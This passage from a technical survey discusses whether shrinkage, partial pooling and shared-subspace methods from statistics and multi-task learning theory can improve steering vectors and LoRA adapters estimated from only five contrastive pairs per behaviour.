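Steering vectors also differ from incomes in that only their direction matters, because the team tunes the steering strength separately. When the common mean is zero, shrinkage multiplies the whole vector by 0.2, and the tuning reverses this scaling. The squared error falls from 4 to 0.8, but the model's behaviour stays the same.

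When the common vector is nonzero, pooling turns the estimate toward the true vector. If the common vector is as long as a typical behaviour's deviation from it, then in high dimensions a vector estimated from five pairs has a similarity of about 0.58 to the true one, compared with 0.71 for the common vector alone and 0.77 for the partially pooled vector. So the team should check that a group of behaviours has a substantial average vector before pooling it. "Warmer" and "less apologetic" may have one.

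### Which assumptions carry over

The normal model treats the tasks as exchangeable, meaning that nothing known beforehand distinguishes one from another. A list that mixes tone, refusal and format hardly fits this assumption. According to *Tuning-Free Covariance-Aware Sequential Shrinkage for Multi-Source Estimation*, a few data sets unlike the target can contaminate a pooled estimate and waste the information in similar ones. Its method draws on the sources one at a time, giving priority to those that look similar to the target. In a test on real data, this reduced the mean squared error by 37.6% compared with using the target's data alone, and by 22.1% compared with the strongest competing method.

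A steering vector has thousands of coordinates, which the team can use to estimate each behaviour's distance from the common vector and set its weight accordingly. This isn't possible for a village with one average income, because the data cannot separate how unusual the village is from its sampling error. Suppose one behaviour's deviation from the common vector has variance 10, while the others have variance 1. With the shared weight of 0.2, that behaviour's error is 6.6, worse than the 4 it has without pooling. A weight of about 0.71, based on its own distance, reduces the error to 2.9.

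Blanchard, Fermanian and Marienwald (2024), in *Estimation of multiple mean vectors in high dimension*, develop this idea without assuming a known grouping of tasks. One of their methods tests which other tasks have means close to the target's and averages over those neighbours. Let $r$ be the largest squared distance between the target's mean and a neighbour's, divided by the variance of the target's own estimate. With many neighbours, the error can fall to $r/(1+r)$ of its unpooled value. With $r=0.25$ this is 0.2, the same reduction as from 4 to 0.8 in the worked example. Their other method chooses the weights directly by minimising a cautious estimate of the error. Its guarantee requires $(N-1)/2\ge\log(17B)$ for $B$ tasks with $N$ examples each, which means at least 15 examples per task for 50 tasks. The method might still work with five pairs, but the theorem does not cover that case.

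Equal noise is a poor assumption for behaviours, since Braun's vectors converged at different rates. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) covers 20 concepts in three models. It finds that the activation differences for "humorous" and "sycophantic" depend consistently on context, while those for "hallucinating" and "moralizing" are stable.

Fay and Herriot's equation allows unequal noise, provided the analyst knows how large it is. Five observations of a single number would give its variance with a standard error of about 71%. A vector's total noise is summed over many directions, and if it spreads evenly over 100 of them, five pairs give the total with a standard error of about 7%. The team could therefore estimate a separate noise level for each behaviour, which Fay and Herriot could not do reliably for each village.

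That calculation treats the five pairs as independent. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* attributes 42% of the variance in the difference vectors to the question, 16% to the prompt and 42% to their interaction. If we treat these shares as variance components, averaging five pairs that differ in both question and prompt leaves 20% of a single pair's noise variance. Averaging five pairs that share one question leaves about 54%, and estimating the noise from the scatter among those pairs would miss most of it. So the team should write each of its five pairs around a different question.

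The derivation also treats the coordinates as independent, although activations at different coordinates usually move together. Blanchard and colleagues measure this with an effective dimension, $(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2/\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^2$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise. It equals 4,096 when the noise has equal variance and is independent across coordinates, and 1 when all the noise lies along one line. The higher it is, the more reliably their tests identify a task's neighbours. Methods that use the full covariance matrix could exploit the correlations, but subtracting 50 means from 250 pairs leaves at most 200 independent deviations, far too few to estimate a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix without further assumptions.

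The most doubtful assumption is that squared error is the right measure of loss. A 10% error in a village's income translates directly into money, while Braun's vectors could point in quite different directions and still steer about equally well on average. Even where squared error makes sense, an optimal estimate stops being optimal after a nonlinear transformation. Rao and Molina note that the best estimate of log income, converted back to dollars, is no longer the best estimate of income.

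Pooling can also strengthen a flaw that all the tasks share. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations from their multiple-choice pairs always separate by answer letter, whether or not they separate by behaviour. If the desired answer were "A" in most of the pairs, the letter would become part of the common vector, and shrinkage would move every behaviour's vector toward it. Small-area estimates would have the same problem if every district's survey used the same leading question.

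### Covariates for behaviours

A behaviour's description is the most obvious covariate, since "warmer" and "friendlier" ought to have similar vectors. The regression prediction $x_j^{\top}\beta$ then gives an estimate before the team has looked at any pairs. For areas where the survey has no respondents, Rao and Molina recommend using this prediction alone. Sun and colleagues trained a hypernetwork that also predicts a steering vector from a description, but with a more flexible function. Partial pooling would add a step that such systems lack. It would average the predicted vector with the vector from the five pairs, using weights that depend on how large the prediction errors usually are.

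Panickssery and colleagues projected the activations onto their main directions of variation and found that the two kinds of response began to separate about a third of the way through the layers. Vectors from earlier layers should therefore carry less information about the behaviour, and a model that pools across layers could give them less weight.

Separability, or how distinct the activations for the two kinds of response are, indicates more about a vector's reliability than about its direction. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* defines a related measure, granularity, which is near 1 when a concept's differences agree about as well across questions as within one question, and well above 1 when they cluster by question. Over the 20 concepts and three models, granularity reliably indicated how well steering would ultimately work. With only five pairs, however, the team would have to estimate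 it from the same examples that produce the vector.

The number of tasks limits how many covariates the team can use. The states for which Rao and Molina list $\tau^2$ each had more than 500 small places, and the largest model had six coefficients. The team has 50 behaviours and would need a separate set of coefficients for every coordinate. It could include a few broad categories and perhaps one or two scores, but not fit a free coefficient for every entry of a long text embedding.

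### Sharing directions instead of means

The vectors for "warmer" and "drier" may point in opposite directions along one line. Their average would then be close to zero, so shrinking them toward the mean would gain nothing, but examples of one would still help locate the line for the other. Using that information requires shrinking the estimated directions toward a shared line. *James-Stein estimation of the first principal component* (2021) took an early step by applying James–Stein shrinkage to the leading direction of variation in a single data set.

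Mauri (2026), in *Empirical-Bayes spectral partial pooling across related tasks*, extends the idea to several data sets. For each group $g$, the method computes the leading directions $V_g$ of the centred data. It estimates a common set of directions $V_0$ from all groups, rotates it with a matrix $R_g$ to line up with the group's own directions, and averages the two:

$$\hat V_g=V_gS_g+V_0R_g(I-S_g)$$

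The diagonal matrix $S_g$ holds one weight for each direction:

$$s_{g,l}=\frac{a_{g,l}^2}{a_{g,l}^2+1/\phi_{g,l}^2}=\frac{\phi_{g,l}^2}{\phi_{g,l}^2+1/a_{g,l}^2}$$

Here $a_{g,l}$ is the strength of direction $l$ in the group's data, and $\phi_{g,l}^2$ measures how far the group differs from the common direction. The weight has the same form as in the normal model, with $\phi^2$ in place of $\tau^2$ and $1/a^2$ in place of the noise. Strong directions stay close to the group's own estimate, and weak ones move toward the common set. A strict shared subspace would instead require every group's directions to lie inside it.

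Mauri simulated four groups with ten directions each, 500 or 2,000 variables, and 200 or 500 samples per group. Partial pooling beat separate estimation throughout, even when the groups had nothing in common. In one of the three kinds of simulation, complete pooling did best when the groups were almost identical. Methods that assume a shared subspace did best, mostly by small margins, when the groups shared many directions exactly. On three gene-expression studies of immune cells, with 156, 628 and 146 samples, partial pooling generally predicted held-out data better than the other methods, though the evidence was weaker in the tests that used the widest range of genes. Mauri leaves theoretical guarantees to future work.

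The team's problem is harder than any of these tests. Each behaviour has only five pairs, which can span at most five directions, while the smallest gene study had 146 samples. The method also describes variation around a mean, whereas a difference-of-means steering vector is itself a mean. Adapters may fit better, because a rank-8 LoRA already consists of a few directions per task, each with a strength.

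### Shrinkage in language-model training

No published study appears to apply James–Stein or hierarchical shrinkage to steering vectors. *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest use in language models, applying shrinkage to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In this training, the model writes several answers to each question, and a program scores them. The update depends on how each score compares with the average for its question, and that average is noisy when there are only a few answers.

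Zeng and colleagues shrink each question's average toward the average of the whole batch. In the basic version, the weight on the batch average is $v/(s+v)$, where $v$ is the noise in a question's average and $s$ is the spread of the true averages. This weight equals $1-w$ in the normal model. They leave out the answer being evaluated when they compute the averages, so the shrinkage does not bias the update.

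A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, was trained on school mathematics problems with two, four or eight answers per question. With shrinkage, final accuracy at these three settings was 55.2%, 57.3% and 58.9%, compared with 54.8%, 56.5% and 58.3% for the best of five alternatives at each setting. These figures are averages over five runs. The weight on the batch fell as the number of answers rose, as the formula predicts. In four other training runs, shrinkage reduced the variance of the updates by 11% to 67%.

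These gains come from a setting much closer to estimating village incomes than to steering. Each question has a single average to estimate, and reducing the squared error of that estimate directly makes training steadier. A test on steering vectors would also have to score the model's responses.

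## What theory says about learning from many small tasks

Shrinkage toward a mean assumes that the tasks' true parameters lie near a common centre. Learning theorists also study tasks whose parameters lie in a shared subspace, and tasks that fall into a few clusters. These assumptions differ in how much the learner must still estimate from a task's own examples. With a common centre, it must estimate every parameter, though it starts from a better guess. With a shared subspace, it must estimate only a few coefficients, and with clusters, it only has to identify which cluster the task belongs to.

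### A common centre

Theodoros Evgeniou and Massimiliano Pontil turned the common centre into a general learning method in 2004. The method fits all tasks at once and penalises each task's squared distance from a centre, which the fit also chooses. When the data for task $j$ amount to one noisy value $y_j$, it solves

$$\min_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T,\ \mu}\ \sum_{j=1}^{T}\left[(\theta_j-y_j)^2+\lambda(\theta_j-\mu)^2\right]$$

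where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Duan and Wang (2022), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, show that the solution is $\hat\theta_j=\bar y+(y_j-\bar y)/(1+\lambda)$ and that one choice of $\lambda$ gives the James–Stein estimator. The weight of 0.2 on a behaviour's own five pairs, from the earlier steering example, corresponds to $\lambda=4$. The penalty also works where no shrinkage formula exists, as with classifiers or adapters, because only the first term changes. In experiments with a later version of the method, Evgeniou, Micchelli and Pontil (2005), in *Learning Multiple Tasks with Kernel Methods*, found that joint learning helped most when there were many related tasks with few data each.

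A good centre also makes a good starting point. *Learning-to-Learn Stochastic Gradient Descent with Biased Regularization* (2019) analyses a learner that starts at a given centre $h$ and takes one gradient step per example, with a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w-h\rVert^2$ on its parameters $w$. Setting $h=0$ gives separate learning. The expected error on new data exceeds the penalised training error by at most an amount proportional to $(\log n+1)/(\lambda n)$, where $n$ is the number of examples. A stronger penalty therefore reduces overfitting, but it costs $\frac{\lambda}{2}D^2$ if the task's best parameters lie at a distance $D$ from $h$. With the best choice of $\lambda$, the sum of the two is proportional to

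$$D\sqrt{\frac{\log n+1}{n}}$$

Halving the distance to the centre thus lowers this bound about as much as quadrupling the number of examples.

### A shared subspace

Argyriou, Evgeniou and Pontil, in *Multi-Task Feature Learning*, gave an early method for the subspace case, with a penalty that limits how many learned features the tasks use between them. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, later worked out how much such sharing can save. In their linear model, an example of task $t$ consists of an input $x$ with $d$ entries and an output

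$$y=w_t^{\top}B^{\top}x+z$$

The $d\times k$ matrix $B$ contains $k$ shared directions, $w_t$ contains task $t$'s $k$ coefficients, and $z$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The task's parameter vector is $Bw_t$, which has the same form as a steering vector $Uz_j$ in a shared subspace. There are $T$ source tasks with $n_1$ examples each, and a new task with $n_2$ examples. The learner jointly fits $B$ and all the source coefficients by least squares, then freezes $B$ and fits only the new task's coefficients.

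Excess error means error beyond that of the best possible predictor. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, its expected value on the new task is at most

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{dk}{n_1T}+\frac{k}{n_2}\right)$$

compared with $\sigma^2 d/n_2$ for learning the new task alone. The first term is the cost of learning $B$, which has $dk$ entries. All $n_1T$ source examples help to determine those entries, so the term shrinks as tasks accumulate. The second term is the cost of the new task's $k$ coefficients. Examples of other tasks carry no information about how this task combines the directions, so even a million source tasks would leave $k/n_2$ unchanged.

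The guarantee has demanding conditions:

- The source tasks must cover all $k$ directions about equally.
- The source inputs must vary in every direction in which the new task's inputs vary.
- Each source task needs well over $d$ examples, and the new task needs well over $k$.

A team with five pairs per behaviour has far fewer than $d$ examples per source task. The theorem better fits a team that already has thousands of examples for each of many behaviours and wants to add another behaviour using only a few examples.

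Extra examples cannot make up for source tasks that cover too few directions. Earlier analyses assumed only that the $T$ source tasks were drawn at random from some population. Du and colleagues point out that under this assumption, an error of order $1/T$ can remain however many examples each task has, even without noise. With few source tasks, a new task may need a direction that none of them used. A team building a library of behaviours may therefore gain more from adding new kinds of behaviour than from adding pairs to existing ones.

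### Five pairs in 2,304 dimensions

Steering vectors are an easier case than regression because each contrastive pair gives a whole difference vector instead of a single number $y$. That vector provides a noisy estimate of every coefficient, so the new task no longer needs more examples than there are directions.

Suppose a model has activations of width $d=2{,}304$ and every behaviour's vector lies in a known 16-dimensional subspace. As in the earlier example, each coordinate has variance 20 for a single pair's noise and 1 for the true vectors, which are now centred on zero. A true vector then has a squared length of about 2,304. Averaging five pairs reduces the noise variance to 4 per coordinate, so the plain average has an expected squared error of $2{,}304\times4=9{,}216$. Projecting the average onto the subspace removes the noise in the other 2,288 dimensions and reduces the error to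 $16\times4=64$. If a tenth of the true vector's squared length lies outside the subspace, the projection also loses that tenth, about 230, and the error is about 294.

The team would have to learn the subspace, however. An optimistic calculation shows how many behaviours this takes. Suppose all of the signal lies in the subspace and the team somehow knew how much of one shared direction each behaviour contains. It could then estimate that direction by adding up the behaviours' vectors, weighted by those amounts. A behaviour has on average $2{,}304/16=144$ of squared length along each direction. After rescaling, the signal in the sum has squared length $144T$ and the noise has 9,216. The share of the estimate that lies along the true direction is therefore

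$$\frac{144T}{144T+9{,}216}=\frac{T}{T+64}$$

This is 44% for 50 behaviours and 89% for 500.

| Estimate from five pairs | Expected squared error | Cosine similarity to the true vector |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 9,216 | 0.45 |
| Shrinkage toward zero with weight 0.2 | 1,843 | 0.45 |
| Known subspace holding all the signal | 64 | 0.99 |
| Known subspace holding nine-tenths | 294 | 0.93 |
| Subspace learned from 50 behaviours | at least 1,360 | at most 0.64 |
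| Subspace learned from 500 behaviours | at least 325 | at most 0.93 |

A good subspace improves the direction of the vector, which shrinkage toward zero does not change. But most of the benefit depends on having hundreds of behaviours. With only its own 50 behaviours, the team would get a lower error than with shrinkage, but it would still be far above 64.

The strict projection's error of 230 outside the subspace does not shrink as the team writes more pairs. At about 200 pairs per behaviour, the plain average is just as accurate. Partial pooling avoids this limit by giving the part outside the subspace its own weight, which is close to zero with five pairs and about one half with 200. With 200 pairs, the error falls to about 116, half that of either alternative.

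### Clusters, and small tasks in place of large ones

*Meta-learning for mixed linear regression* (Kong, Somani and colleagues, 2020) studies when many tasks with few examples can make up for a lack of tasks with many examples. In its model, each task is a linear regression whose vector of $d$ coefficients is one of $k$ fixed vectors, so the tasks form $k$ clusters. If every task had more than $d$ examples, the learner could fit each task separately, and about $k\log k$ tasks would be enough to find all the clusters. With a single example per task, existing methods needed exponentially many tasks.

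Their algorithm works between these extremes, in stages that need tasks of different sizes:

1. It finds the subspace that contains the $k$ vectors, using tasks with as few as two examples. For two examples of one task with coefficients $\beta$, the product $y_1y_2\,x_1x_2^{\top}$ has expected value $\beta\beta^{\top}$, because the noise in one example is independent of the noise in the other. Averaging these products over tasks reveals the subspace, although no single task comes close to revealing its own coefficients.
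2. It projects larger tasks onto the subspace and groups them by distance. Each of these tasks needs about $\sqrt k$ examples, and the algorithm needs about $k^{3/2}$ of them.
3. It assigns the remaining small tasks to the nearest cluster, which takes about $\log k$ examples each, and uses their data to refine the cluster's vector.

A new task also needs only about $\log k$ examples, and Kong and colleagues prove that no method can generally manage with fewer.

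Small tasks can replace large ones, but only in very large numbers. The subspace stage needs about $dk^2$ examples in total. With $d=2{,}304$ and $k=16$, that is about 590,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, or 118,000 tasks with five examples each. Steering vectors would need fewer because each pair supplies a whole vector.

*Robust Meta-learning for Mixed Linear Regression with Small Batches* (Kong, Somani and colleagues, 2020), a sequel by the same group, reports that the original algorithm's predictions can become arbitrarily bad if a few tasks are outliers or if the medium-sized tasks have slightly fewer than $\sqrt k$ examples. The revised algorithm tolerates outliers and needs only about $\log k$ examples in each medium-sized task, provided there are more of these tasks.

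Both savings come from treating every task in a cluster as identical. If "warmer" and "friendlier" fell into one cluster, they would get the same intervention, and more examples would never separate them. The original analysis also assumes that inputs follow the same distribution in every task, and leaves open the case where the distributions differ. This assumption easily fails for behaviours, since prompts that test refusal look nothing like prompts that test formatting.

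### Guarding against outlying tasks

A squared penalty moves each estimate by a fixed fraction of its distance from the centre, so the tasks that fit the assumption worst move farthest. In the earlier example, shrinkage raised the error of one unusual behaviour from 4 to 6.6. Duan and Wang avoid this by leaving the distance unsquared:

$$\min_{\theta,\gamma}\ \sum_{j=1}^{T}\left[f_j(\theta_j)+\lambda\lVert\theta_j-\gamma_j\rVert\right]$$

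Here $f_j$ is the average loss on task $j$'s examples, and $\gamma_j$ is the value the task would have under the assumption about relatedness. Depending on the version, $\gamma_j$ is the common centre, a cluster's centre or a point in the shared subspace.

The effect is easiest to see when each task has a single mean to estimate. If a task's own average $\bar x_j$ lies within $\lambda$ of the centre $\hat\theta$, the estimate moves all the way to the centre. If it lies farther away, the estimate moves by exactly $\lambda$:

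$$\hat\theta_j=\bar x_j-\min\{\lambda,\ |\bar x_j-\hat\theta|\}\,\operatorname{sign}(\bar x_j-\hat\theta)$$

Estimates for similar tasks are therefore pooled completely, while the estimate for an outlier task stays near that task's own data. Outliers also have limited influence on the centre. The Census Bureau similarly capped how far any place's income estimate could move.

Suppose that all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the tasks have parameters within a distance $\delta$ of some centre, and that the rest may lie anywhere. With noise of a fixed size, $n$ examples per task and $\lambda$ proportional to $\sqrt{(d+\log T)/n}$, the average squared error is at most of order

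$$\frac{d}{Tn}+\min\left\{\delta^2,\ \frac dn\right\}+\frac{\varepsilon d}{n}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term is the error of complete pooling when all tasks are identical. The second is the cost of real differences, and it never exceeds $d/n$, the error of separate learning. The third is the cost of not knowing which tasks are the outliers. The learner needs to know neither $\delta$ nor $\varepsilon$, and Duan and Wang prove that no method can improve on this order by more than a logarithmic factor.

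The theorem's constants, however, are large. For the single-mean problem with 50 tasks, the smallest $\lambda$ it permits is about 21 standard errors of a task's own average. An estimate could move that far from its data without violating the guarantee, so in practice Duan and Wang choose the constant by cross-validation. Their general theorem also requires more than about $d$ examples per task.

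They tested the method on motion data from 30 volunteers who carried a smartphone at the waist. Each volunteer was a task, and the classifier used 101 variables to distinguish sitting from five other activities. The rates below are averages over 100 random splits of the data.

| Assumption | Test error, strict version (%) | Test error, adaptive version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (separate learning) | 1.95 | – |
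| Common centre | 3.48 | 1.12 |
| Clusters | 2.15 | 0.84 |
| Shared subspace | 1.30 | 0.80 |

The strict common-centre version is complete pooling, and it did worse than no pooling. Allowing each volunteer a correction cut the common-centre version's error by two-thirds, to below that of the strict subspace version. With corrections, the choice between clusters and a subspace made little difference. However, each volunteer supplied at least 225 training examples, more than twice the number of variables, so the results do not show how the corrections behave with five examples each.

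### The no-free-lunch theorem

An adaptive method can find related tasks when they are the majority. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) proved in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* that finding the useful tasks can be impossible when they are a hidden minority, even if every task has the same correct answer.

Their theorem concerns classification into two classes. A parameter $\beta$ between 0 and 1 describes the noise in the labels. For some constant $C$, the probability that a classifier $h$ disagrees with the best classifier is at most $C\,\mathcal E(h)^{\beta}$, where $\mathcal E(h)$ is its excess error. At $\beta=1$, a classifier that often disagrees with the best one must do noticeably worse. At $\beta=0$ the condition is empty, and the labels may be close to coin flips wherever the two disagree. The theorem applies under these conditions:

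- The same classifier is best for every task.
- The noise parameter $\beta$ is below 1.
- Each of the other tasks has $n$ examples, with $1\le n<2/\beta-1$.
- The number of other tasks is large enough, which in the proof means exponential in $n$.
- The learner sees all the data but has no information about which tasks are close to the target.

Any such learner has an expected error of at least order $n_D^{-1/(2-\beta)}$ on some collection of tasks, where $n_D$ is the number of examples of the target task. The learner could reach the same order using only the target's examples, so the other tasks don't guarantee a faster rate. With five examples per task, the condition on $n$ requires $\beta$ below one third, which means fairly noisy labels.

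The proof depends on the label of one input. A few informative tasks always return this input with its correct label. Many uninformative tasks return it rarely, with a label that is correct only slightly more than half the time. Occasionally, an uninformative task returns it $n$ times with the same wrong label, so its data look exactly like those of an informative task. With enough uninformative tasks, these coincidences obscure the evidence from the informative ones.

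Ranking the tasks by closeness to the target removes the obstacle. Hanneke and Kpotufe measure closeness by a transfer exponent $\rho$, under which $n$ examples of another task count as about $n^{1/\rho}$ examples of the target. With $\rho=2$, 100 examples count as 10. Their procedure pools the closest task's data, then the two closest, and so on. At each step it keeps the classifiers that fit the pooled data about as well as the best one, and it returns one that it kept at every step. On the same collections of tasks, this reaches any desired accuracy if there are enough tasks. The ranking can be approximate, because mistakes do little harm unless they move a task across the best cutoff for pooling.

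The team could rank the other 49 behaviours by how similar their descriptions are to the target's, although similar wording does not guarantee a low transfer exponent. Each target would need its own ranking because transfer is not symmetric. One task's examples may concentrate on the cases that are hard for a second task, even if the second task's examples don't do the same for the first.

More examples per task do not remove the difficulty. *When More Data Doesn't Help* (Hanneke and Xu, 2026) proves a version of the result for any number $n$ of examples per task, provided that $\beta$ is strictly between 0 and 1 and there are at least $n^{n\beta/(1-\beta)}$ tasks. When $\beta=1/2$, the minimum is 3,125 tasks with five examples each, or ten billion tasks with ten each. It is still unknown whether a learner could adapt with fewer tasks.

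The theorem limits how well a learner can select tasks in this construction, but pooling the tasks still helps. With five examples per task and 3,125 tasks, a learner who knew which tasks were good would have the equivalent of about 1,070 good examples, ignoring constants. A learner who did not know could get the equivalent of at most about 280, and pooling all the tasks comes close to that.

Duan and Wang's guarantee is consistent with these results because its gains require most tasks to lie near the centre. Hanneke and Kpotufe likewise show that a learner can benefit without a ranking of the tasks when a fixed share of them is close to the target, and that pooling everything is nearly optimal when $\beta=1$. The danger for the team is a long, mixed list in which each behaviour has only one or two useful relatives.

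### From theorems to fitted interventions

These theorems apply only loosely to language models. Several of them require more examples than parameters, and even a small adapter has tens of thousands of parameters per matrix. But LoRA produced near-perfect translations after ten examples, which suggests that parameter counts overstate the difficulty. A bound of order $d/n$ doesn't account for what the model learned before adapter training, so a team may succeed even if it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

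Another difference is that Duan and Wang assume each task's loss curves upward around a single best parameter vector. A LoRA adapter has no such vector, because replacing $B$ with $BR$ and $A$ with $R^{-1}A$ leaves the product $BA$ unchanged for any invertible matrix $R$. Two adapters can therefore have identical effects and very different parameters, so distances and averages are meaningful for the products $BA$ but not for the separate factors.

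Du and colleagues come closest to deep learning with a theorem about a network with one hidden layer. The network learns its hidden layer from the source tasks, then retrains only its output layer on the new task. The theorem limits the size of the weights instead of fixing the number of directions, so sharing can help even without an exact low-dimensional subspace. But it requires every task to have the same input distribution, and a transformer has many layers whose effects interact.

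The team can still measure some of the theorems' conditions on steering vectors. One is the distance between two behaviours, provided the team first removes the contribution of noise. In the example with 2,304 dimensions, the squared distance between two unrelated true vectors is about 4,608, but between their five-pair averages it is about 23,040. Kong and colleagues solve the same problem in regression by splitting each task's examples in two. For steering, the team would compute the difference between the behaviours from two pairs of each, compute it again from the other three, and take the inner product of the two results. Independent noise cancels on average, so the inner product estimates the true squared distance, with a standard error of about 880. Five pairs can therefore show whether two behaviours are related even though they estimate each vector badly. If the noise lay in only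 100 directions, the standard error would be about 3,800, and the check would be nearly useless.

The team can also use the singular values of the matrix of fitted vectors to check whether the behaviours are spread across all the shared directions or concentrated in a few, although with five pairs per behaviour the smaller values mostly reflect noise. They can compare the activations on different behaviours' prompts to see whether the inputs vary in the same directions.

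The team cannot check the other conditions, because five examples are too few to estimate the noise parameter $\beta$ or a transfer exponent. Duan and Wang's bound adapts to the unknown $\delta$, but they note that one cannot tell from the data how small the bound is for a given set of tasks, because the error in estimating $\delta$ is as large as the quantity to be measured. The team would have to use held-out examples to judge how much pooling helps.

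The team could test whether real interventions share a subspace by writing several hundred pairs for one behaviour, so that its vector is well measured, and computing a subspace from the other behaviours. They would then find what share of the vector lies inside that subspace. The worked example assumed 90%, while a random subspace of 16 directions would hold about 0.7% of a vector of width 2,304.

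## Whether fitted adapters and steering vectors share structure

Pooling can help only if the right interventions for different tasks resemble one another. Researchers have tested this by fitting many interventions separately, usually on ample data, and looking for shared structure. The results for adapters seem to conflict, since one study rebuilds unseen adapters from shared directions and another finds adapters that are nearly orthogonal.

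### Rebuilding adapters from shared directions

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, looked for common directions in 500 LoRA adapters for the language model Mistral-7B. Each adapter had learned a different task from Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks with written instructions. In a LoRA adapter's two factors, the rows of $A$ are directions it reads from the layer's input, and the columns of $B$ are directions it writes to the output. The method handles each factor separately, one layer at a time:

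1. Stack the $A$ factors of all the adapters. At rank 16, 500 adapters give 8,000 rows, each 4,096 wide.
2. Subtract the average row $\mu$ from every row.
3. Take a singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which the rows vary most, and keep the top $k$ as the columns of a matrix $U$.
4. Rebuild an adapter by moving each of its rows $a$ to the nearest point in the shared subspace:

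$$\hat a=\mu+UU^{\top}(a-\mu)$$

Kaushik and colleagues apply the same steps to the columns of $B$ and report that 16 or fewer directions hold most of the information in every layer. In 8,000 random rows of this width, the top 16 directions would hold only about 1% of the variance.

They then set aside nine tasks, computed the shared directions from other tasks' adapters, and used them to rebuild adapters for the nine tasks. They scored the answers with Rouge-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the same order. The original adapters scored 73.7. The rebuilt ones scored 55.8 with directions from 50 adapters, 66.1 with 150, 71.9 with 250 and 72.3 with 450. The team has 50 behaviours, which matches the lowest-scoring case, and adapters fitted on five pairs would be far noisier. The study's error bound for the subspace includes the average error of the individual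 adapters, which does not shrink as more adapters are added.

This comparison leaves out Mistral-7B with no adapter, so it does not show how much of each adapter's improvement remains after rebuilding. If the plain model scored 50, for instance, a rebuilt adapter scoring 55.8 would keep only a quarter of the improvement. The rebuilding also starts from an adapter already trained on that task's own data. It shows that the subspace can represent an adapter for a new task, but not that five pairs would be enough to find the right point in it.

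The subspace may also have more than 16 directions. The shared version of the 500 adapters takes a nineteenth of the memory, which corresponds to roughly 120 directions per factor if every factor keeps the same number. A rank-16 adapter for a square matrix of width 4,096 would then have 3,840 coefficients to learn instead of 131,072 parameters.

In a more direct test, Kaushik and colleagues took each of six language-understanding tasks, froze shared directions drawn from the other tasks' adapters, and learned only the coefficients. The average score was 84.0, compared with 83.7 for ordinary LoRA. An image classifier with about 10,000 coefficients scored 1.6 points below full training on photographs of food and 8.7 points below on flowers. The language tasks have thousands of training examples each, so this test does not show how well the method works with five examples.

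### Updating the subspace as tasks arrive

*Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning* (Kaushik, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) describes Share, a method that builds the subspace gradually, for teams that add behaviours one by one and so cannot start with 500 adapters. Share starts from one or more adapters and computes shared directions as above. When a new task arrives, it copies a few of the top directions and trains the copies and their coefficients on the new data. It then rebuilds all the earlier adapters from their stored coefficients, stacks them with the new one, and repeats the decomposition. Finally, it projects every adapter onto the updated directions to get new coefficients. Share does not need the earlier tasks' data for any of these steps.

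Share learned the same six language tasks in sequence with about a hundredth of LoRA's parameters per task. It averaged 78.7, compared with 83.4 for separate LoRA adapters. Nearly two-thirds of the shortfall came from one task, judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, where Share scored 68.4 and LoRA 86.8. Answering "yes" to every pair also scores 68.4, so Share had apparently learned nothing about this task. The task came second in the sequence, when the subspace reflected only one earlier task, and its score stayed low even as the subspace improved.

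The final subspace contained a better solution for the paraphrase task. When the researchers trained the coefficients further, with access to data from earlier tasks, the paraphrase score rose to 87.0 and the average to 83.4. This suggests that the team would benefit from keeping every behaviour's examples and refitting the early behaviours once the subspace has improved.

In the Share experiments, subspaces that started from different subsets of tasks also became more than 95% similar by the fifth task. But the set had only six tasks, so any two sequences had most of their tasks in common by then, which makes this weak evidence for a universal subspace.

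### Adapters for single documents

In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured similarity between adapters that each store the contents of one short passage. They trained some in the ordinary way, on either the passage's text or questions and answers about it. Two hypernetworks, Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE, generated the others directly from the passage. For each adapter, the researchers multiplied the factors to get the full update $BA$, joined the updates from all layers into one vector, and compared these vectors across passages.

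| Model | Source of the adapters | Mean cosine similarity | Squared length along the leading direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Trained on text | 0.005 | 0.6% |
| Gemma2-2B | Trained on questions | 0.014 | 1.5% |
| Gemma2-2B | Doc-to-LoRA | 0.144 | 15.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained on text | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained on questions | 0.025 | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | SHINE | 0.888 | 88.8% |

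If the updates for 500 passages were orthogonal and equal in length, each one's direction would account for 0.2% of their total squared length. The adapters trained on text are close to this minimum.

The last two columns nearly match because the leading direction is almost exactly that of the average adapter. If $N$ updates have unit length and an average pairwise similarity of $\bar c$, their mean has squared length $\bar c+(1-\bar c)/N$. For SHINE this is 0.888, the same as the share along the leading direction. SHINE therefore writes nearly the same large update for every passage, and the differences between passages must be in the remaining 11%.

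Shrinking the trained adapters toward their average would gain almost nothing, since the average accounts for at most about 3% of their squared length. But low similarity does not prove that the ideal updates are unrelated, because noise also lowers it. In the earlier example with five pairs per behaviour, two separate estimates of the same steering vector would have a similarity of only 0.2. A useful control would be to train two adapters on the same passage from different random starts. If these were also nearly at right angles, we could learn little about the passages from the measurement.

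### How both results can hold

Adapters can use the same small set of directions and still have updates at right angles. For example, if one adapter reads input direction 1 and writes output direction 1, and another reads input direction 1 and writes output direction 2, the similarity between their updates is zero.

The same can happen at full scale. Suppose every adapter's update to a given matrix has the form

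$$\Delta W_i=U_{\text{out}}\,C_i\,U_{\text{in}}^{\top}$$

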